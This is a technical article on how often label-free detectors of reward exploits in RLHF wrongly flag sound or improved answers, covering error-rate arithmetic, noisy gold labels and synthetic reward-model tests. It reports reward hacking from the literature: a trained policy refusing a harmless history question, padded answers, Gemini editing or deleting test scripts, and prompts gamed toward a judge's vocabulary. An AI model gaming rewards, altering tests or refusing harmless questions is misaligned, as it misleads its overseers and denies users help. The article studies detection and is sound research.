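# False positives of label-free reward-exploit detectors, measured against gold preferences

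## Reward exploits and the flags that look for them without labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer training sequence called post-training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe as three steps.

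Developers start with a model that can only continue text. When Lambert gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. So developers first train the model further on example questions with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model gives recognisable answers to questions, though often not very good ones.

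Next, the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the proxy reward model. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The comparisons are only relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong, but the trained reward model can score any answer to any prompt without a person reading it.

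In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It starts as the SFT model. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but takes less compute because it changes no parameters. The model draws n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

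### How score and quality come apart

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A user asks why it took so long to catch serial killers in the 1970s and 1980s. The SFT model gives a short, passable answer, saying that some killers left no evidence, others deceived the police, and the justice system worked less well than it does now. After reinforcement learning, the policy refuses to answer and tells the user to seek professional help, delete any violent content and disconnect from the internet. The history question is harmless, so the refusal is a worse response. Miao and colleagues attribute it to the policy overfitting to patterns that the reward model scores highly, such as caution, and producing them whether or not the question calls for them.

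Padding is the other common case, but a padded answer can also contain a real improvement, as an example from Miao and colleagues shows. Asked what soil suits a cactus, the SFT model recommends a mix of sand, gravel and organic matter. The trained policy's answer covers drainage, nutrients and acidity, wishes the reader happy and healthy plants, and then gives unrequested instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. Miao and colleagues class this answer as an exploit because it drifts off topic, but they also fault the SFT answer for leaving out acidity, which the padded answer includes.

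A reward exploit is an output that earns a high proxy reward through a flaw in the reward rather than through quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains the flaw behind padding. Suppose that among the answers people compared, the longer one was reliably better. The reward model learns that longer is better, which holds within the range of lengths it has seen. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy past that range, where extra length keeps raising the score but no longer improves the answer. Gao and colleagues mention having seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

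A trained model can give a bad answer without exploiting its reward. Lambert discusses early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a program), and warns against blaming the training method alone. Hidden instructions, separate safety filters and the guidelines developers wrote for their data also affect what a user sees.

The terms "proxy" and "gold" also come from Gao and colleagues' paper. The gold preference is whatever judgement an experiment treats as true. Ideally it comes from people, but human judgements are expensive, so researchers often use a stand-in such as a much larger reward model. Even human judgements are slightly unreliable. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

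Overoptimization is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Both usually rise at first, because the reward model is a decent guide to answers like those it learned from, but at some point the gold reward starts to fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong thing to measure.

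Overoptimization describes the average behavior of a training run, while an exploit is a single output, so knowing that a run is overoptimized is not enough to identify which answers to distrust. A run whose gold reward is falling can still produce many answers that beat the SFT model's, and a run whose gold reward is rising can already contain exploits.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same gap in two newer kinds of training that don't use rewards learned from human comparisons. In one, an AI judge replaces the human annotators, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's biases. In the other, an automatic check such as a unit test or a mathematics checker supplies the reward. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented justification.

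### Why fresh labels are scarce

Having people review what the policy is now writing helps counter reward exploits. Gao and colleagues recommend periodically collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model on them, and Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 went through fourteen rounds of data collection.

Each round of preference labeling is slow and expensive. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, by Lambert's account, and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks go mostly to calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Developers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. Comparisons are also most useful when they concern answers from the current model or a close relative, and the policy changes with every training step, so month-old labels are of rather little use for judging its current behavior.

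Individual labels are also noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, so reliable labels require asking several people about each of a great many answers. They point out that the reward model exists to remove the need to ask a person about every output. During most of a training run, then, the only scores for the policy's new answers come from the reward model whose flaws are in question.

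### What a label-free flag is

A label-free flag marks an output as a suspected reward exploit without using any new human judgements of the policy's outputs. Its input is a prompt and an answer, often with numbers from inside one of the models as it processed them. A formula turns these into a suspicion score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the flag marks the output.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the clearest examples of a flag that doesn't require a person to read any answers. The score is the distance between a policy's answer and the distribution of SFT answers in the reward model's internal representation. The paper's example threshold flags an answer if an ordinary SFT answer would have less than a 1% chance of being that far away.

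Most proposals belong to one of three families, which differ in where they look for something odd.

**Disagreement among several reward models.** Coste and colleagues train five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points. The intuition is that a flaw in one model is unlikely to appear in all five, so an answer that only one scores highly is probably exploiting that model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) takes a similar approach but measures uncertainty with a single reward model, which outputs a range of plausible scores instead of one number.

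**Unusual position in a reward model's internal representation.** A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before scoring it. Similar answers get similar representations. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *InfoRM* that answers showing signs of overoptimization tended to have representations far from those of the SFT model's answers. The distance measure described above grew out of this work. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's representations of typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a warning.

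Some flags look for unusual internal activity in the policy, the model that writes the answer. The energy-loss work tracks how much the overall size of the signal drops across the policy's last layer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups answers by how each would change the model's parameters.

"Label-free" is a matter of degree. The reward models were themselves trained on human comparisons. The gradient method forms its groups without labels, but an expert then has to inspect samples to decide which group contains the exploits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which also uses the policy's internals, trains its classifier on a model deliberately fine-tuned to exploit rewards. Its detector falls outside the definition because it is built for known exploits, but it is a useful comparison.

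Developers also use the score in different ways. Some would stop a training run when the share of flagged answers jumps. Many methods use no threshold and subtract the suspicion score from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid suspicious answers. We can call all of these flags because each can produce a false positive, but the consequences differ. A false positive sent to a human reviewer wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken penalty teaches the policy to avoid that kind of answer, and the error goes unnoticed because the answer has no label.

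### Why a flag for the unusual can catch progress

Nearly all of these methods rely on the argument that a reward model's scores are trustworthy for answers like those it learned from and doubtful for other answers. They therefore treat an answer as suspect when it scores high but differs from the training answers.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that nobody has checked the reward model's score on an unfamiliar answer, not that the answer is bad. Successful training should also produce unfamiliar answers, since its purpose is to get the policy to write things that the SFT model would not have written.

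Miao and colleagues print another answer to the serial-killer question, from a policy trained with their energy-loss penalty. It is several paragraphs on understaffed police departments, missing forensic tools, slow courts and a public that did not yet recognise serial murder as a distinct kind of crime. They judge it better than the SFT model's answer of a few sentences. But both this answer and the refusal are much longer than the SFT answer and cover different ground, so a crude measure of distance from the SFT answer, such as length or shared wording, would flag both.

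Yu and colleagues adapt their prediction-error score from curiosity, a technique used to train agents that explore an environment by trial and error. In that setting, a large prediction error means that the agent has reached somewhere new, and the training algorithm gives it a bonus. Yu and colleagues instead train their predictor once, in advance, and subtract the error as a penalty. But a large error could still be a sign of a promising answer, and the error alone doesn't show whether a given answer deserves the penalty. They recognize this danger, and criticize an earlier method, which kept the selected answers statistically close to the model's usual ones, for shutting out "genuinely better responses that are slightly out-of-distribution".

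Detector designers reply that answers can be unusual in different ways. The KL penalty resists every departure from the starting model, but a well-chosen internal measurement might respond only to the departures that go with exploits. Miao, Ding and colleagues report that, on their distance measure, exploits stand far out from the SFT answers while the trained policy's normal answers stay close to them. If that holds generally, the problem largely goes away. But this is an empirical claim, and testing it requires someone to label which answers were exploits and which were better, even though the method was designed to work without those labels.

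The first question is how often a flagged answer is a real improvement, meaning that the gold preference ranks it above the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. The second is whether the exploits in researchers' tests resemble those that appear when companies train their models, since the gold preferences in these tests usually come from a larger model or a short list of known faults.

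## What counts as a false positive and how to calculate the rate

A flag is a false positive when it marks an output that is not a reward exploit. But researchers define exploits in three ways, and the same flags can look accurate under one definition and inaccurate under another.

### Three definitions that disagree

One way to identify a false positive is to check whether the flagged output is a real improvement on the SFT model's answer. If it is, the flag was a mistake. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the same idea to whole policies, and counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below a base policy's. In its traffic example, a policy rewarded for average speed leaves cars waiting indefinitely on an on-ramp, so commuters do worse than with ordinary human drivers.

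This comparison doesn't account for why the output scored well. The padded cactus answer could beat the SFT answer because it mentions acidity, even if much of its score came from the padding.

Another way is to count a flag as a false positive if the proxy reward does not overstate the gold reward by much. This catches exploits that leave quality unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that raised a language-model judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favourite vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

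"By much" is hard to define because the two rewards need a common scale, and the gap between them depends on the proxy's units and starting point. For example, a proxy that adds three points to every gold score overstates every output, but it ranks outputs exactly as the gold reward does, so using it to pick the best of n answers cannot systematically lower quality. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the base policy. For single outputs, the equivalent is to subtract the average gap on SFT answers, though this still requires choosing a tolerance.

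The easiest way to decide whether an output is an exploit is to check it against a list of known exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents programming problems along with test files that the agents could edit. Their list of reward hacks includes writing the expected answers into the program and changing the tests. In one run, Google's Gemini changed the test script but also submitted a correct program. This is an exploit according to the list, although the program passed the hidden tests. In six other runs, Gemini deleted the test script and submitted a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues classed the deletions as misbehavior short of reward hacking, so whether an alarm on those runs is false depends on whether the list includes such deletions.

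A listed behavior can also appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a language-model judge, for example by adding a bonus for certain words. Early in one run, before the policy began to exploit the bonus, those words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. They therefore count hacking as having started only when the biased score has diverged from the unbiased one and the shortcut is also common among high-scoring outputs.

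The table shows how the definitions classify a flag on four kinds of output.

| Flagged output | Gold preference compared with the SFT answer | Gap between proxy and gold | List of known exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer that adds one useful fact and beats the SFT answer | Wrong flag | Correct flag | Correct flag |
| Correct program where the SFT model's failed, with an edited test script | Wrong flag | Wrong flag | Correct flag |
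| Bad answer that wins reward with a trick nobody has listed | Correct flag | Correct flag | Wrong flag |
| Sound answer, fairly scored, no better than the SFT answer | Correct flag | Wrong flag | Wrong flag |

Comparing outputs with the SFT answer handles the bottom row poorly. The output there is fine but not an improvement, so the flag does not count as wrong. Sorting outputs into exploits, real improvements, and neutral outputs that are neither is clearer. A false positive is then a flag on any output that is not an exploit, and the false discovery rate is an upper limit on the share of flags that fall on real improvements. This limit holds only if no output belongs to two groups, so experimenters have to decide in advance how to classify an answer that is padded but better.

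### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are exploits, a base rate of 10%. A detector flags 80 of the exploits and 45 (5%) of the other 900 outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-exploits | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-exploits that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are exploits (80 of 125, or 64%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged outputs that are not exploits (45 of 125, or 36%). The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are not interchangeable, because they divide the same 45 mistakes by different totals.

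Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of exploits that the flag catches) and *f* for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up *bd* of all outputs and wrong flags make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-b)f}{bd + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.36.$$

If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are exploits, the same detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Of its 65 flags, 49 are wrong, or about 75%.

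Dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate shows the effect more quickly. 80% over 5% gives 16, so the detector is 16 times as likely to flag a given exploit as a given non-exploit. Multiplying the ratio of exploits to non-exploits by 16 gives the ratio of correct to wrong flags, so 1 to 9 becomes 16 to 9, and 1 to 49 becomes 16 to 49. Half the flags are correct when there is one exploit for every 16 non-exploits, a base rate of about 6%.

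Other fields have the same problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines tools that predict rare violence and shows that, at a base rate of 1%, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for half its flags to be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

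Test sets for exploit detectors often contain a much higher share of exploits than this example. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits. On that mix, the flag in the example would mark 400 exploits and 25 genuine answers, for a false discovery rate of 6%. Precision measured on a balanced set therefore can't predict precision in a training run. The false positive rate is more likely to carry over, but it varies a lot between detectors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 2.2% to 35.3% on roughly balanced data. On the 900 non-exploits above, those rates would produce about 20 and 318 wrong flags.

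Even the false positive rate carries over to a new set of answers only if the non-exploits are similar. The 1% threshold from Miao and colleagues sets the rate only for ordinary SFT answers. Sound answers from a trained policy may well be further from the SFT distribution. If so, the detector will flag more than 1% of them, and we can't tell from the threshold how many more.

The base rate of exploits also changes during training. In almost all the runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues reproduced hacking, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. If the flag's error rates stay constant, its false discovery rate is highest early in the run, when exploits are still rare and a warning would be most useful.

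### How many wrong flags are improvements

Suppose 30 of the 45 wrong flags in the first batch fall on neutral outputs and 15 on real improvements. The false discovery rate is still 36%, but only 15 of the 125 flags, or 12%, fall on improvements. If a paper reports only the 36%, readers can't tell what share of the flags fell on improvements.

The overall false positive rate can hide a higher rate among real improvements. If only 100 of the 900 non-exploits are real improvements, the flag marks 15% of the improvements but under 4% of the neutral outputs. A detector that flags unusual outputs is especially likely to flag improvements, because they tend to be unusual too. Experimenters can measure this only by labeling improvements separately, which requires a gold comparison with the SFT answer as well as a check for exploits.

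### Why raw agreement misleads

Accuracy, the share of outputs on which the flag and the gold label agree, can mislead when exploits are rare, because nearly all the agreement comes from ordinary outputs that the flag didn't mark. In the batch with 20 exploits, the two agree on 947 of 1,000 outputs, or 94.7%, but a flag that never marked anything would agree on 980. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that accuracy leans toward the larger class.

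Cohen's kappa avoids the worst of this problem by correcting for the agreement expected by chance, so a flag that never fires scores zero. But kappa still depends on the base rate. With the same error rates, the flag's kappa is 0.68 in the batch with 100 exploits and 0.36 in the batch with 20. The four counts in the table are more informative than any single summary of them, and if a paper reports them, readers can use them to recalculate these measures for their own base rate.

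### Noisy gold labels

So far the example has assumed perfect labels. Real labels have to come from outside the training run, and they contain mistakes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that when an automatic checker supplies the reward, no monitor can be guaranteed to tell exploits from correct answers without outside labels. They let the monitor see everything the run produces, including prompts, answers, rewards, gradients and the policy's parameters. They then compare a situation in which every answer the checker accepts is correct with one in which some accepted answers are exploits. Because true correctness never enters the training, both situations leave the same record, so a monitor's detection rate in the second must equal its false-alarm rate in the first. A label-free flag may still work if exploits happen to look unusual, but no one can confirm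 from the record alone that they do.

Suppose annotators label the outputs and err 25% of the time, whether or not an output is flagged. This error rate is plausible, because two annotators who each err independently 25% of the time would agree on 62.5% of labels, which is within the 60 to 75% range that Coste and colleagues give for agreement between human annotators.

Of the 45 wrong flags, the annotators recognise three quarters, about 34. They also mistake a quarter of the 80 flagged exploits for sound answers, which adds 20. The apparent false discovery rate is

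$$0.36 \times 0.75 + 0.64 \times 0.25 = 0.43.$$

This kind of noise pulls every share toward the middle. The true share of 75% in the batch with fewer exploits would appear as 63%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for language-model judges, whose errors raise low scores and reduce high ones.

Annotation errors distort the detection rate much more. Across the whole first batch, the annotators correctly identify 75 of the 100 exploits but also label 225 of the 900 other outputs as exploits, which makes the apparent base rate 30%. Because exploits are rare, the mislabeled outputs outnumber the correctly identified exploits. The flag marked only 71 of the 300 outputs labeled as exploits, so it appears to catch 24% of exploits when it actually catches 80%.

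If the annotators' error rates are known, the calculation can run backwards. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978 with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which they use to work out how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. To estimate the false discovery rate, let *q*₁ be the chance that annotators recognise a non-exploit and *q*₀ the chance that they recognise an exploit:

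$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{apparent share} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.43 + 0.75 - 1}{0.75 + 0.75 - 1} = 0.36.$$

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the sampling error, so with 125 flags and one label each, the 95% interval around 36% runs from about 19% to 53%, even if the 25% error rate is known exactly. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the researchers had only 32 uninfected people from whom to estimate the test's false positive rate.

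The formula can also give an impossible, negative rate. With 25% label error, it corrects an apparent false discovery rate of 20% to −10%. Edwards and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

Error rates measured on one set of answers may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same judge to grade two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another's made the better model appear worse, with high confidence. Annotators' error rates measured on SFT answers may likewise be wrong for flagged outputs, which are the least like SFT answers.

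### When the gold labels and the flag share a bias

The correction also assumes that gold errors are unrelated to the flag. Suppose instead that the gold labels come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which also gives unfamiliar answers low scores. It mislabels 18 of the 45 wrongly flagged outputs as exploits. Because of the same bias, it mislabels only 8 of the 80 flagged exploits as sound answers. The gold labels then show 27 + 8 = 35 wrong flags in 125, or 28%.

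This gold model can still have an error rate of 25% over the whole batch. An experimenter who knows that figure and applies the formula gets 6%. The true rate is 36%, so the correction turns a moderate underestimate into a severe one.

A gold model that overrates the same exploits as the proxy raises the apparent false discovery rate instead. If it mislabels half of the 80 exploits as good answers and mislabels the usual quarter of the other 45, the apparent rate is 59%, and the correction wrongly raises it to 68%. Wang, Hao and colleagues may have seen this kind of leniency. Some of their exploiting models lost little on a general benchmark scored by a language model, and they suspect that the exploits matched that evaluator's preferences.

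Medical researchers have long studied shared errors, because a new test and the reference test often fail on the same patients. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated two standard corrections for an imperfect reference. The better one recovered the right answer when the errors were independent, but both failed when the errors were clearly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test catches 80% of cases. The test appears to catch 96% when it is judged against a reference that catches only half of the cases but tends to catch the same ones as the test.

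More gold labels reduce independent noise. If three annotators each err independently 25% of the time, their majority vote errs about 16% of the time. More labels do not reduce shared bias, and language models share a good deal of it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies as judges. Each was right on more than 90% of comparisons, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues saw little difference between same-provider and different-provider judges. Under either finding, using a gold model from another company does not guarantee independence. Most label-free flags are not language-model judges, so these figures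 do not measure how much a flag's errors overlap with those in its gold labels, but they are a reason for experimenters to test whether the errors are independent.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

People can measure the shared bias directly by labeling a small random sample of the flagged outputs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method for combining such a sample with cheap model labels for the remaining outputs.

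Suppose a longer run produces 1,000 flags. A language model labels all of them, and people label 100 chosen at random. The model marks 28% of the flags as wrong, both in the 100 and in the remaining 900. People find 36 wrong flags in the 100. The estimate is the model's 28% plus the 8-point difference between people and model, which gives 36%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased even when the model's labels are biased, because the human sample captures that bias. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so any errors in them carry over into the estimate.

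How much the model labels help depends on how often they match the human ones. With the 100 human labels alone, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. If the model and human labels differ on 10 of the 100, adding the model labels cuts the margin to about 7 points, roughly what another 100 human labels would achieve. If they differ on 20, this simple version of the method barely reduces the margin. More refined versions give the model labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

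A human sample is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human raters. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a difference that looked highly significant but was entirely false. Arawjo's software applies this kind of correction automatically and does not report any statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

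### Checking only the flagged outputs

Reviewers with little time tend to read only the flagged outputs. In the first batch, they would read 125 outputs and find 80 exploits and 45 false positives. This is enough to calculate the precision and the false discovery rate, but not the share of exploits the flag catches, which also depends on how many exploits are in the 875 outputs they did not read. The flag catches 80% of exploits if those outputs contain 20, and 29% if they contain 200.

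The false positive rate is affected much less, as long as exploits are a minority. It rises only from 5% (45 out of 900) in the first case to 6.25% (45 out of 720) in the second. But reviewers who calculate the rates from the checked outputs alone will get an absurd 100% for both the false positive rate and the detection rate, because every output they checked was flagged.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. Similarly, Gabor and colleagues reviewed every case that any of their detectors flagged but could only spot-check the rest, so they report verified false positives alongside a lower bound on how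 often models hacked.

Reviewers can fix this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg–Greenes method, which applies the share of cases found among checked results to the unchecked ones with the same test result. If reviewers read 100 of the 875 unflagged outputs and find 2 exploits, they estimate that the flag missed about 18 exploits and caught 82% of all exploits.

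The estimated detection rate is unreliable when the flag misses few exploits, because each exploit found in the sample represents almost nine. Finding 5 would lower the estimate to 65%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. If the 875 include 20 exploits, a sample of 100 has about a 9% chance of containing none.

A detector's own flags can't serve as the correct labels for outputs that nobody has checked, because the detector would then be scored as right every time. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) had expert labels for 2,156 episodes and only detector labels for another 13,091, so it left those 13,091 out of its performance figures.

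### What a small audit can show

Suppose reviewers read 30 flagged outputs, chosen at random, and all 30 are exploits. The observed false discovery rate is zero, but if the true rate were 10%, the chance of drawing 30 correct flags would still be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual 95% upper limit is the true rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 30 outputs it is 9.5%, so this audit is compatible with nearly one flag in ten being wrong.

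Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives a good approximation of the upper limit at 95% confidence. A clean audit of 200 outputs, about the size of some published audits, lowers the limit to 1.5%, and a limit below 1% requires about 300 outputs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 30 clean results are consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

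The textbook margin of error assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable for small samples. For zero wrong flags in 30, it gives an interval from zero to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for samples of fewer than a few hundred, and also finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, perform poorly. Better methods give wide intervals for samples this small. If reviewers find 11 wrong flags in 30, close to the 36% in the example, one standard alternative (the Wilson interval) runs from 22% to 54%.

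All these limits assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewers who err 25% of the time would call about a quarter of the flags wrong even if every flag were correct, and their chance of approving 30 in a row would be about 1 in 5,600. A perfect score from such reviewers would suggest that they knew the outputs had been flagged and agreed for that reason. Mixing in unflagged outputs and hiding which are which guards against this. Reviewing the unflagged outputs also gives an estimate of how many exploits the flag missed.

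## Tests in which a larger reward model plays the human

Human audits stay small because every label costs money. A larger reward model that supplies the gold preferences can score every output of a training run, whether or not a detector flagged it. Gao and colleagues introduced this setup to measure overoptimization, and several later studies of disagreement among reward models use it. Gao and colleagues did not test a detector, but their setup provides nearly all the data needed to calculate a false discovery rate.

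### The synthetic setup

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers and used the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy to write pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for the earlier InstructGPT system, scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for validation.

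The researchers then trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, which showed only which answer had won, not by how much. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. Finally, the researchers optimized a policy against one proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The optimization did not use the gold scores.

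The researchers made the scores comparable by shifting each reward model's scale so that the SFT policy averaged zero, and they scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore roughly one standard deviation above the average SFT answer.

### How gold reward rises and falls

The experiment measures the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the SFT policy. For best-of-n, this follows directly from n:

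$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Gao and colleagues work with the square root of the divergence, *d*, and found that a short formula describes the gold reward for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how quickly the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm grows slowly, so the decline is more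 gradual.

The researchers found these formulas by trying different curves, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. β shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

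Runs with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward at any given distance from the SFT policy, so the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not separate good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, distance from the SFT policy is a poor flag for exploits, because penalizing it also gives up improvements.

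### An overstated score can belong to a better answer

The proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward even before the peak, and part of this gap is harmless. Gao and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which the proxy score is the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both follow bell curves, the expected gold score of an output with proxy score *x̂* is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

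Picking outputs with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected gold score of 2, so the proxy overstates its quality by 2 units on average. But its gold score varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has a better than 99% chance of beating the SFT average. Its chance of beating one randomly drawn SFT answer to the same prompt is lower, about 95%, because that answer may also be good.

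This output could count as an exploit if we define one by the gap between proxy and gold, but it is almost certainly a real improvement over the SFT answer.

Suppose we add a second proxy with independent noise and use a disagreement flag, which marks an output when the first proxy's score exceeds the second's by an amount that only 2.5% of SFT answers reach. The second proxy would score the example output at about 2 on average, and the flag would mark 26% of such outputs. About 99% of the marked outputs would still beat the SFT average, and about 90% would beat a random SFT answer. The flag correctly finds scores that noise has inflated, but nearly all the outputs it marks at this proxy score are good answers.

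Real reward models show some of the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. With 3-billion-parameter models, the picks scored 2.88 on the model that chose them, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. The same picks scored 2.35 on models that had gone through separate pretraining (the initial training on general text). The first model's scores therefore overstated the gain, but about three quarters of it remained when the other models scored the picks.

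Independent noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls, because in the formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, which consisted of pairs of SFT answers. On those answers the proxy has to extrapolate, as in the earlier example of answer length, and its errors are no longer random but tend to grow in the direction of the optimization. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the noise and β as mostly reflecting failures of extrapolation.

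Early in optimization, most answers with inflated proxy scores should therefore still be real improvements. After the gold score peaks, more of them should be answers that are not improvements at all. A detector that checks only for inflated scores will flag both.

### Penalizing disagreement

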